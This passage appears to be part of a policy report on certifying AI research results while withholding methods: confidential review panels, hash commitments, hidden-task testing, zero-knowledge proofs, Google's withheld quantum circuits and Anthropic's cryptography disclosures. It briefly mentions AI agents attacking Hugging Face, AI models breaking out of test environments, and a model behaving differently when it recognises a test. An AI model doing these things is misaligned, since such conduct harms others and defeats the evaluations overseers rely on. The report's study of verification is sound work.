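Some companies already restrict this kind of knowledge among their own staff. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI company, covers insights that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Conjecture labels each internal project secret, private or public, and staff may discuss secret projects only with selected individuals. A company with such a policy would have to include the journal's reviewers among those individuals.

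Reviewers need to understand large training runs, and many people with that knowledge work for frontier labs. Vishwarupe and colleagues would appoint a panel of five to seven people, drawn from academics, staff of government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators, for fixed three-year terms. The academics must not have received funding from a frontier lab in the previous two years. Panel members would step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, held a significant stake in the company or had close family working there.

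Most of these rules guard against favouritism towards the laboratory that submits the work. Capability research also needs protection from reviewers with ties to the laboratory's rivals. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let industry researchers advise the panel, without a vote, when the panel lacks the right expertise. That may be reasonable for a safety test, but for a training method it could reveal the secret to a competitor. Their rules also do not stop a reviewer from joining a rival company the month after the review.

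AI companies have similar fears about the outside evaluators they are starting to admit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, companies and evaluators have discussed having laboratory staff watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A journal could go further and make reviewers wait a year before joining a competitor, but many qualified people would then refuse to review.

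How strict the rules need to be depends on why the laboratory is withholding the method. A careful expert from a rival company could review the package if the laboratory fears only misuse, but not if it wants to slow its rivals or protect its profits.

### Reading the package

In the NeurIPS proposal, panel members would read the material in a secure environment run by an outside host, such as a national AI safety institute. They could not make local copies, the host would log their access, and everyone involved would sign a confidentiality agreement. The host would know who the authors were, but the panel would receive a package without their names. With a large training run, though, the code could easily reveal which company had written it.

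These precautions would make it hard to steal a huge set of training data, but they would do much less to protect an idea that a reviewer could remember and explain to someone else. Suppose each reviewer has a 2 percent chance of leaking the method within a month. The chance of at least one leak is about 6 percent with three reviewers and 13 percent with seven. In the earlier hypothetical example, secrecy delayed a rival by four months, or by one month if someone leaked the method early. A 13 percent risk reduces the expected delay to 3.6 months, which is a tolerable loss. If each of the seven reviewers had a 10 percent chance of leaking, the expected delay would fall to about 2.4 months. A small panel is therefore safer, though more likely to miss a mistake.

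Reviewers could also leak the method by using AI tools. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, November 2026) explains why two medical journals still forbid reviewers to use them. Peer review depends on confidentiality, and uploading a manuscript to an AI service shares its contents, which may then become training data. The editors admit that they cannot check what kind of AI model a reviewer uses. With capability research, the service might belong to the rival the authors most want to keep the method from.

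A complete ban on AI models would badly slow down reviewers who had to read a large body of code. The host could instead provide a model on a machine with no outside connection. Jackson and colleagues object that even a private system might carry material from a manuscript into the reviewer's later work, so the host would have to wipe the machine after each review.

### Rerunning the experiment

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel of five to seven people would spend a total of 40 to 60 hours on each paper, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per person. That is enough time to read the records and question the authors, but far too little to repeat a large experiment. An independent rerun would need its own staff and a lot of computing power.

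For a rough cost estimate, suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reviewers would have to repeat both the new method's run of 1 × 10²⁴ operations and the standard run of 3 × 10²⁴. Together, the runs would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. A thousand chips would finish them in almost four months. At one hundredth of the scale, both runs would cost about $56,000 and take just over a day on the same thousand chips.

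Most certifiers could afford to repeat the experiment only on small models. They could do this at two or more scales to see whether the saving shrinks as models grow, then check the laboratory's own records for the largest run. These checks would catch a badly tuned comparison and probably an invented result, but they would not rule out that the saving disappears at full size.

The laboratory could lend the reviewers its own machines for a full rerun. Reviewers might choose the settings and watch the run, but they would be relying on equipment the laboratory controlled. Sometimes they would have little choice. TechNewsWorld's *Scientists Press AI Researchers for Transparency* (2021) reports that Google researchers said releasing the training code for a breast-cancer screening system was unfeasible because the code relied so heavily on internal tools, infrastructure and hardware. A black-box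 test of the finished model would avoid this difficulty, but it could confirm only the scores, not how much computing power the training used.

*Epistemic Norms* suggests using a lottery to choose some important safety claims for independent verification. A journal could adapt this idea if it had the money for one full-scale rerun a year. Laboratories would not know in advance which result the journal would pick, so each would risk exposure if it exaggerated.

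### Deciding what to leave out

Authors who want to keep a profitable method secret have a reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing it. The journal therefore has to judge whether withholding the method is justified, as well as whether the result is true. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide release decisions into what is released, when, and to whom. Reviewers who consider these choices separately could, for example, let a laboratory withhold its training data for six months without letting it withhold the test results too.

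*Epistemic Norms* sets out a procedure for these decisions. A committee answers five questions:

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
- How plausible is the harm, and how large?
- Would redaction or controlled access reduce it?
- Which level of the ladder applies?
- On what date, or under what condition, will the committee reconsider?

If the committee cannot answer all five questions, it should not approve the restriction. Otherwise its members sign a public log entry listing the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsideration. Anyone can challenge the decision. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, then reviews it.

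In capability research, this procedure could give the laboratory that wants to withhold its method two of the three seats on the smallest committee allowed. That committee consists of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, but a company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. A journal would do better to let its authors present their case to the committee without voting on it.

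The questions are also designed for cases where the danger is misuse, so they don't fit a laboratory that wants to slow its rivals. Such a laboratory should instead have to estimate how long those rivals would need to find the method on their own, and say whether it will use the method in its next model. *Epistemic Norms* also accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate reason to withhold and handles it through the same ladder. A journal could do the same, provided readers could tell from the public record which reason it had accepted.

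Control over the wording of the verdict is a separate problem. Reuters reported that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all of its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

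Evaluators can also feel pressure from a company that has no formal veto. OpenAI redacted parts of a report by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, on the incident in which agents powered by its models attacked Hugging Face. The researchers stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that fear of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A journal that depended on a few frontier labs for submissions would have the same reason to be lenient. To limit this pressure, it could let the lab mark passages that would reveal the method, have its own editors rule on each one, and disclose how much they removed.

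Laboratories might also submit only their successes, or take a rejected result to a more lenient journal. Vishwarupe and colleagues deal with part of this by having the conference's senior organisers, rather than the authors, choose which institution hosts the review. Separate journals would need a shared register of submissions, opened before the reviewers reach a verdict.

### The certificate

The NeurIPS panel would write a public statement of 200 to 500 words on each paper it reviewed, listing any caveats, who had stepped aside and where the review took place. In an invented example, the panel supports a laboratory's safety claim but notes, among other things, that the automated judge disagreed with human raters in about 8 percent of a small sample. Readers learn about this weakness without seeing the secret test questions.

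For the one-third method, a journal could print something like this, with invented details:

> Three reviewers with no current ties to any frontier lab examined the laboratory's complete training package and the records of its runs. They ran the new method and a well-tuned standard method at two smaller scales. The new method reached the same average score on the named tests with 31 to 36 percent as much computing power. The reviewers checked the records of the full-scale run but did not repeat it. The journal holds a sealed copy of the package and will publish it on 1 July 2027, or earlier if another group publishes the method.

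The reviewers refer only to the "complete training package" because rivals could learn where to look from a longer description. They also do not claim that the saving would hold for larger models.

The two schemes differ on whether reviewers should sign such a statement by name. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have them give their role on the panel instead. *Epistemic Norms* calls for naming the committee members responsible for each decision to withhold, so that someone has a reputation to lose. If the training method is valuable, publishing the names would also show rivals whom to recruit and thieves whom to hack. The journal could wait to publish the names until it opens the deposit.

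### The deposit

With a sealed copy, readers may eventually see the method and find mistakes that the reviewers missed. If the reviewers run their tests from the sealed copy, they also confirm that it contains everything needed to repeat the result, at least at the scales they tried. If nobody runs it, the journal may open it years later and find that a file is missing.

The right opening date depends on the reason for secrecy. A laboratory worried about misuse would want time for others to build defences. One that wants to slow its competitors needs the seal only until they find the method themselves, which in the earlier example takes six months from the announcement. After that, the seal only keeps the method from everyone else. A laboratory that asks for five years should have to explain whom it still fears or admit that it is protecting its profits.

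A release condition such as "when the risk has fallen" could keep a method secret forever if the laboratory decides when it has been met. A fixed date is safer, with any extension requiring a new decision by people outside the laboratory. The journal would also have to protect its archive, since unpublished methods from several frontier labs would be an attractive target. It could lock each package with a key held by a separate institution, and spread out the release dates so that a rival did not get many methods at once.

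### Who could run it

Existing journals have editors, archives and reputations that make their approval worth having. Few, if any, have secure reading rooms or large numbers of chips, and most rely on unpaid reviewers.

Conferences have more reviewers who know machine learning, but they are already overloaded. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received around 40,000 submissions in 2026, up from around 20,000 the year before. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit their first trial to five confidential reviews per conference cycle. Still, NeurIPS has changed the field's habits before, when other leading conferences adopted the reproducibility checklist it introduced in 2019.

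A new journal for alignment research plans to pay reviewers and have them write a short guide to each accepted paper's main contribution and caveats. A certificate would fit that format. But the journal is starting with theoretical work and does not yet plan to publish replications, so a large training experiment would be well outside its scope.

A government body could provide secure facilities and legal penalties for leaks, and national AI safety institutes already test unreleased models. But a government body's interests may differ from a journal's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that verification authorities review research before publication to check that it stays within agreed limits, a different task from deciding whether a result is true. Foreign laboratories might also hesitate to give a valuable method to a government that could use it.

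A consortium of AI companies would have the money, chips and expertise to certify results. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could certify results only if the member companies paid for it without seeing the submissions, because they are the rivals a laboratory would be hiding its method from.

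A laboratory can also assemble its own committee. OpenAI did this when it gave five physicists an unpublished 1,147-page proof and let them decide on its release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. This is quick, but a committee formed for one result has no past decisions for outsiders to judge it by, and it is less independent because the laboratory created it.

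The most workable arrangement would probably be for a journal to choose the reviewers and publish their verdict, while a safety institute provides the secure room and runs the code. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar division, with several hosts so that the system does not depend on a single government or budget. The laboratories could pay for reruns through a common fund, so that no company pays its own reviewers directly.

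### Whether it would still be a publication

Many scientists would say that a paper nobody can build on is not a publication. In 2020, 31 scientists criticised Google's breast-cancer paper in *Nature* for leaving out its code and much of its method. Benjamin Haibe-Kains, the lead author of the criticism, told MIT Technology Review that the paper was "more an advertisement for cool technology" (*AI is wrestling with a replication crisis*, 2020). Certifying results while keeping the methods secret would also conflict with Woit's *A Modest Proposal*, which calls for mathematicians who use AI agents to publish a detailed account of how the agents reached a proof, even when the proof itself is public.

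*Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. It argues that publication is mainly a way to certify knowledge, and only secondarily a way to spread it. But the paper is about research produced by AI. It aims to separate whether a finding is sound from how much a human contributed, and does not propose hiding the methods. It also points out that readers chiefly need to know whether they can trust a finding. That is true of a doctor choosing a treatment or an official estimating how fast AI is improving, but a researcher who wants to improve the one-third method needs the method itself.

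Even Haibe-Kains and his colleagues accepted a limited form of certification. They wanted trained, independent investigators to have access to the data and verify the analysis when licensing or other insurmountable obstacles prevented researchers from sharing the data with everyone. They meant this as a minimum for such cases. It would be a much larger concession to allow the same for methods that researchers could release but would rather not.

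The case for that concession is that without it, researchers who keep a dangerous method secret risk losing priority and credit for it, and outsiders have only the company's word. Holz similarly complains in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified recent incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments.

A journal can meet this need and still distinguish a result certified without a published method from a full paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues would label papers "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim", so that readers and hiring committees could see the difference. The one-third result would be labelled "Confidentially Reviewed" until the journal opened the deposited package. If the package was incomplete, the journal could withdraw both the certificate and the laboratory's claim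 to have been first.

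## Ways to check a claim without seeing how it was achieved

Anyone who reads a secret method could leak it, so a certifier has good reason to check as much of a claim as possible without reading the method. The one-third claim has four parts: that the laboratory had the method by a certain date, that the finished model reaches certain scores, that training used a third of the usual computing power, and that the new method caused the saving. The simplest tools check only the date or the scores. Computing power and cause are much harder to check from outside.

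### Sealing a document with a hash

A cryptographic commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure H that turns a file of any length into a short code, often 256 bits long. The laboratory writes up its method, picks a long random value and publishes

h = H(document, random value).

When the laboratory later releases the document and the random value, anyone can recompute the code h and compare it with the published one. The scheme is binding if nobody can find a different document that gives the same code, which stops the laboratory from swapping in a better method afterwards. It is hiding if readers can learn nothing useful about the document from the code. A 256-bit code has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so searching for a second match is infeasible.

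The random value matters because people can guess short documents. In late November 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had broken an important encryption system. Someone who knew the title of the company's forthcoming paper posted a hash of the title without a random value, and by the next morning the title was public. According to The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026), the security researcher Michael Debono proposed a 16-word title whose hash matched. The Turkish report *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü* adds that the guesser used AI models. The Block says the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted the hash, while thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* says it was Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano.

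If a laboratory published a hash of a one-line description of its training method, a rival could hash a million plausible descriptions in seconds and look for a match. If the laboratory added a long random value to the description before hashing it, the rival would have to guess that value too.

Posting a document's hash commits a laboratory to its content and shows that the document existed by that date, but the laboratory could have made up the method described. It could also commit to 50 conflicting explanations of the saving it claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. A public register of every commitment a laboratory makes would expose this.

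### Testing the model on hidden tasks

A black-box test can show whether the model does what the laboratory announced. The certifier writes tasks the laboratory has never seen, gives them to the model and marks the answers, without needing to know how the laboratory trained it.

Suppose the model solves 240 of 400 tasks, or 60 percent. Another 400 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.45 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 4.8 points, so the model's true success rate probably lies between 55 and 65 percent. A laboratory would pass if it had announced 62 percent, but not 75 percent. The certifier would need four times as many tasks to halve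 the margin.

The formula covers only luck in the choice of tasks, and it assumes that the tasks are independent. A certifier learns less from ten questions about the same computer program than from ten about different programs. If the model runs on the laboratory's machines, the laboratory could also cheat by passing the questions to a larger model or by giving the model more time to think than it had announced. The certifier could prevent this by running the model on its own machines, but the laboratory would then have to hand over the weights.

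The one-third claim needs a more demanding test, because the test must show that two models are equally good. If each model solves about 60 percent of 400 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6.8 points. If cutting computing power to a third normally lowers a model's score by 5 points, the test could easily miss that loss, and a worthless method might pass. With 1,600 tasks for each model, the margin falls to 3.4 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows it further.

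Safety claims are harder still to check, because the failures that matter may be rare. A model that misbehaves in 0.75 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 400 tests in a set of 400. A clean record on 400 tests therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 0.75 percent. At that rate, a model handling ten million requests a day would misbehave 75,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that can recognise a test may not.

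### Publishing questions with hashed answers

Some tests are dangerous to publish because their answer keys would help an attacker. A set of questions about making biological weapons, with the answers attached, would amount to a manual. Hashing the answers lets developers test their models on such questions without receiving the key.

Several experts each write questions and answers in their field. They hash every answer together with its question and send the result to an auditor, who never sees the answers in plain text. The auditor passes each expert the questions written by the others. The experts answer those they can, hash their answers in the same way and send them back. The auditor drops questions that too few experts answered, or for which their hashes differ, and publishes the rest with the hashed answers. A developer can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches the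 published one.

The format suits only questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single letter gives an unrelated hash. The answers must also be hard to guess, since anyone can crack a yes-or-no question by hashing both words. An auditor can slow guessing by choosing a hash function that takes a processor core about a minute per guess. Trying 10,000 chemical names would then take one core about a week, but a thousand cores would need only ten minutes. An attacker with a fairly good language model could also use it to try the most likely answers first.

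A hashed benchmark protects the answer key, but a developer can still lie about the score, so outsiders would need to watch the test or run it themselves.

### Checking computing power and cause

Two models can give identical answers even if one took three times as much computing power to train. To check a claimed saving in computing power, auditors need the training logs, which record how many chips ran, for how long, and how the model improved during training. They can multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the operations each chip performed per hour, then compare the total with electricity or cloud bills.

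The auditors also have to decide what counts as part of the training. Suppose the final run used 1 × 10²⁴ operations, but the laboratory had already used 2 × 10²⁴ generating the training text with a larger model. The total is then 3 × 10²⁴, the same as for the old method, so the new method saves no computation. Auditors who checked only the log of the final run would miss this, even if that log were complete.

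Auditors can test whether a log is genuine without repeating the whole run. The laboratory saves a copy of the model after each thousandth of the training and publishes a commitment to all the copies. The auditors pick 30 of the thousand intervals at random and repeat only those, checking that each saved copy leads to the next. At the prices assumed earlier for a rerun, this would cost about $42,000 instead of $1.4 million. If the laboratory had faked a tenth of the intervals, the auditors would have about a 4 percent chance of missing all of them. But if it had cheated only once, by swapping in a better model halfway through, they would miss it 97 percent of the time. They would also have to allow for small differences in how chips round numbers.

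Even a genuine log does not show that the new method, rather than better data or more careful tuning, caused the saving. The usual way to find out is to train again with the method removed and everything else unchanged. Chance also affects training, so each version needs several runs. Mertens and colleagues found that models from one company can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so comparing a single pair of models can mislead.

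The laboratory could give auditors a switch for the method, so that they could compare results with it on and off without learning what it is. But a laboratory could easily make the switch turn off some ordinary tuning as well, which would exaggerate the gain. Somebody the auditors trust would have to read the code behind the switch to check that it does nothing else.

### How zero-knowledge proofs work

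A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple version, a checker who cannot tell red from green has one ball of each colour. The checker holds the balls behind their back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again. A person who can see the colours says each time whether the checker swapped them.

If the balls differ in colour, the person always answers correctly and the checker accepts. This property is called completeness. If the balls are the same colour, the person can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Soundness is the property that false claims almost always fail. The procedure is also zero-knowledge, because the checker hears only whether they swapped the balls, which they already knew. They end up convinced that the balls differ but still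 do not know which one is red.

Modern systems do the same for computer programs. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows readers that the program ran correctly, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The private input could also be a large file, and the program a test that the file has to pass.

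For an AI model, the private input could be the weights. The laboratory would publish a commitment to them and prove that a model with exactly those weights gave certain answers to a set of questions, so it could not swap in a larger model for the test. With a hashed benchmark, it could also prove the model's score while keeping both the weights and the model's answers private.

### What such proofs cost for neural networks

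Producing a proof takes far more work than running the computation it covers. Google's March 2026 circuit proof covered a run of several billion processor steps. A model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A 500-token answer therefore takes 10¹⁴ operations, around 10,000 times as many as a run of ten billion steps.

A neural network's calculations can be checked without repeating them all, because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, takes about 10¹² multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed product C, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail if the random numbers come from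 a large enough range. Proof systems designed for neural networks can use such checks, though whoever makes the proof must still do the original calculation and commit to the results.

Training is a much larger problem. The one-third method's run of 10²⁴ operations is about a hundred trillion times as long as ten billion steps. Proving the whole run step by step is infeasible, and would still be far from feasible with a system thousands of times more efficient. Proof systems also work with exact arithmetic, whereas training uses rounded numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order in which chips add them.

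Such proofs would have limits even if they took little computation. A laboratory could prove that it had run a certain program on certain data for a certain number of steps, but the proof would not show where the data came from, how many failed runs came first, or whether the laboratory had tuned the old method fairly. Someone would have to turn each of these questions into a precise statement that a program could check, and "fairly tuned" has no agreed definition. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are therefore more promising for checking small experiments than for fully certifying a result.

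### Google's withheld quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team provided the closest working example of a result certified without publishing the method. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography with Shor's algorithm, a known procedure. No such computer exists yet, and people planning defences need to know how large it would have to be.

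In 2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher on the team, found a way to perform the attack with about a tenth of the computing resources. Google had always published such work in full. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) recounts that the plan to publish this result met resistance because quantum computers might arrive before some companies had changed their encryption. The compromise was to publish the amount of computing resources the attack needs and prove that figure without showing the circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) says Google consulted the US government first and urges other teams to do the same.

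Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) withheld their method in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* to prevent misuse. They still wanted to publish an estimate of the resources an attack would require, because people who overestimate them may wait too long to switch to safer systems. They also wanted to support the estimate with evidence, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, and an unsupported claim that an attack had come to require few resources could do damage even if it was false.

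They proved a narrow statement about point addition, an arithmetic step that accounts for most of the computing resources the attack needs. The statement was that Google had a circuit for this step that used at most 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that largely determine running time. A second circuit used more qubits, 1,425, but only 2.1 million gates.

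Readers can use published methods to calculate from these figures how many gates and qubits the whole attack needs. The attack performs 28 point additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates for looking up stored values. For the first circuit, that gives (2.7 million + 0.197 million) × 28, or about 81 million gates, within the 90 million Google announced. The attack also needs 16 extra qubits, for a total of 1,191. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes if it had done half the work in advance.

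To make the proof, they wrote a program that takes a secret circuit as its input and does four things:

- It publishes a hash of the circuit, which serves as a commitment.
- It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own contents.
- It simulates the circuit on every input and checks the answers.
- It counts the gates and qubits and checks them against the limits.

Google ran the program inside SP1, software that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly. SP1 split the run into pieces of about four million steps, proved each piece and combined the results into one short proof. Succinct, the company behind SP1, says in *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* that such a disclosure would have been impractical two years earlier because it would have needed months of specialised development.

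The test inputs are derived from the circuit itself so that Google could not choose easy ones. Any change to the circuit changes all 9,024 tests. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass them all with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Even someone who tried billions of faulty circuits would have almost no chance of finding one that passed. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few wrong answers, so the circuit does not have to be correct on every input.

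### How the proof failed and how the secret came out

In April, Trail of Bits made a false proof that Google's checker accepted. It appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit used almost six million. Keegan Ryan had found that the program did not check whether each operation was of a valid type, so an invalid operation could run without being counted. Ryan also found that the program allowed one qubit to serve as both the input and the output of a gate. This let a circuit erase information, which real quantum gates cannot do.

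Google fixed the bugs, and its own results remained valid. But for about two weeks, readers of the proof relied on software that would have accepted an impossible circuit. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Ryan could find the errors only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions. A laboratory that wanted outsiders to trust a proof about its training method would have to publish its checking program too, which could reveal something about the method.

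Two months after the announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) that needed slightly more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports that by September an open challenge to improve such circuits had produced ones that needed fewer resources than either, though the groups count resources somewhat differently.

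| Source | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per point addition | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Withheld |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Withheld |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Published |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Published |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | 1,162 | 1.7 million | From an open challenge |

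Schrottenloher did not have to break the zero-knowledge proof, because Google's team had described the key idea, a way of multiplying numbers with less memory, in an earlier paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney admits that the team knew anyone could combine the two, and that it did not expect the secret to last the year.

He now thinks the approach was a mistake and writes, "We should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution draws attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing it could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, and criminals or hostile states can learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

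Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, agrees that hiding a design while publishing the resources it needs was self-defeating in a field built on shared techniques. The dates give this some support. The multiplication idea had been public for months without anyone else publishing such a circuit, and a matching circuit appeared two months after the announcement. But this is only one case, and Schrottenloher was already an expert on the problem.

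Outsiders could check Google's precise claim without seeing the circuit, which is encouraging for AI laboratories that want to prove their own results this way. But a training method would be harder to check because, unlike a circuit, it is not a single file with known correct answers that a program can test quickly. A laboratory's earlier papers could also reveal its secret, as Google's did.

### Trusted people inside the laboratory

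The remaining option is to let trusted people see what others cannot. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each frontier lab, with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. By November 2026, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei, who wanted a law to require them across the industry.

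Evaluators with that access could answer questions that can't be answered with the other tools. A journal's reviewers would see only what a laboratory sent them, but evaluators inside the laboratory could look for failed runs it left out, ask staff where the training data came from, and check whether engineers had tuned the old method carelessly. If the laboratory claimed to be withholding the one-third method to slow the race, they could also check whether it was using the method in its own next model.

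But Amodei designed the role around safety, and certifying research results would be an extra job. The evaluators would need time and computing power for comparison runs. They would also learn many methods, which would make them a greater leak risk than a reviewer who reads one paper.

Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators, so the evaluators need the right to publish their conclusions, including unfavourable ones. The company can reasonably ask them to remove details that would reveal a method, but it should not be able to remove the finding that the method saves only 10 percent. Companies and evaluators were still arguing over editorial control in October 2026, so this right is not yet secure.

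### What Anthropic released about its encryption attacks

The paper whose title leaked in November described an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new encryption standards that the US standards agency, NIST, chose to withstand quantum computers. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the results.

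Anthropic shared its results privately on 16 November with several cryptographers, who later issued a joint assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It also gave drafts to the US government. On 30 November it published four papers containing the full attack and its proofs, but it did not release the model. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also released the main claims in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

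CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found no practical danger. The computation needed for the attack grows much more slowly than expected as n, one measure of the lattice's size, increases. But the two standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength in another way. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking their smallest versions. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) points out that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security consequences people draw from it. Here, readers needed the cryptographers' judgement as well as the proof.

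Anthropic had therefore published its method after two weeks of private review. It had handled an earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in much the same way, telling the scheme's designers in June and later publishing full papers. Martin describes two weeks of rumours during the lattice review, including false claims that RSA, a widely used encryption system, had been broken. Some researchers blamed the secrecy for needless panic.

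Anthropic also announced that it had tried and failed to extend the attack into a practical threat. This claim was much harder to check, because a published proof can show that an attack works but not how hard anyone looked for a better one. CIRG asked frontier labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

Another set of discoveries comes closer to a certified bare result. On 2 December, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were unrelated to the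 lattice papers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The public therefore has to rely on statements from two companies and three government bodies, without a specific claim that outsiders could test. The companies support the government's call to move faster to the new standards and plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, which is expensive enough to suggest they take the weaknesses seriously. If an attack could already break real keys, the companies could prove it with a black-box test in which outside cryptographers create a new key and the companies break it. A zero-knowledge proof might work for a weakness that is still theoretical, if someone could state the claim precisely without revealing the weakness.

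### Which tool suits which claim

A certifier could combine these tools to check the one-third method. The laboratory would commit to its method and logs before the audit began. The certifier would use hidden tasks to test the scores, and trusted people would check the computing power and the comparison runs.

| Claim | Commitment | Black-box test | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted people with inside access |
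|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: "the model solves 60 percent of these tasks" | Fixes which model the claim is about | Strong evidence, within the margin of error | Can show that one fixed model gave the answers, at high cost for large models | Can confirm that the tested model is the announced one |
| Efficiency: "training took a third of the computing power" | Fixes the logs before auditors choose what to check | No evidence about training cost | Possible for small runs, far too costly for a full one | Strong evidence if they see every run and the source of the data |
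| Cause: "the new method produced the saving" | Fixes the method and the planned comparison in advance | Useful only with a second model trained without the method | Can show that both runs followed set programs, but not that the comparison was fair | Strong evidence if they can repeat the comparison several times |
| Safety: "the model is safe enough to release" | Fixes the test and the pass mark in advance | Can reveal failures but cannot rule out rare ones | Can confirm the result of a named test, but not that it was the right test | The broadest evidence, though the verdict is still a judgement |

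## Cases in which journals printed results without methods

Journals have several times printed a discovery without its details, or delayed publishing a paper while recording who made the discovery first. The best-documented cases come from nuclear physics, the study of dangerous microbes, and AI for medicine and biology. They differ in what the researchers withheld, who decided this, how others checked the result and how long the secrecy lasted.

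### Nuclear physics, 1939 to 1946

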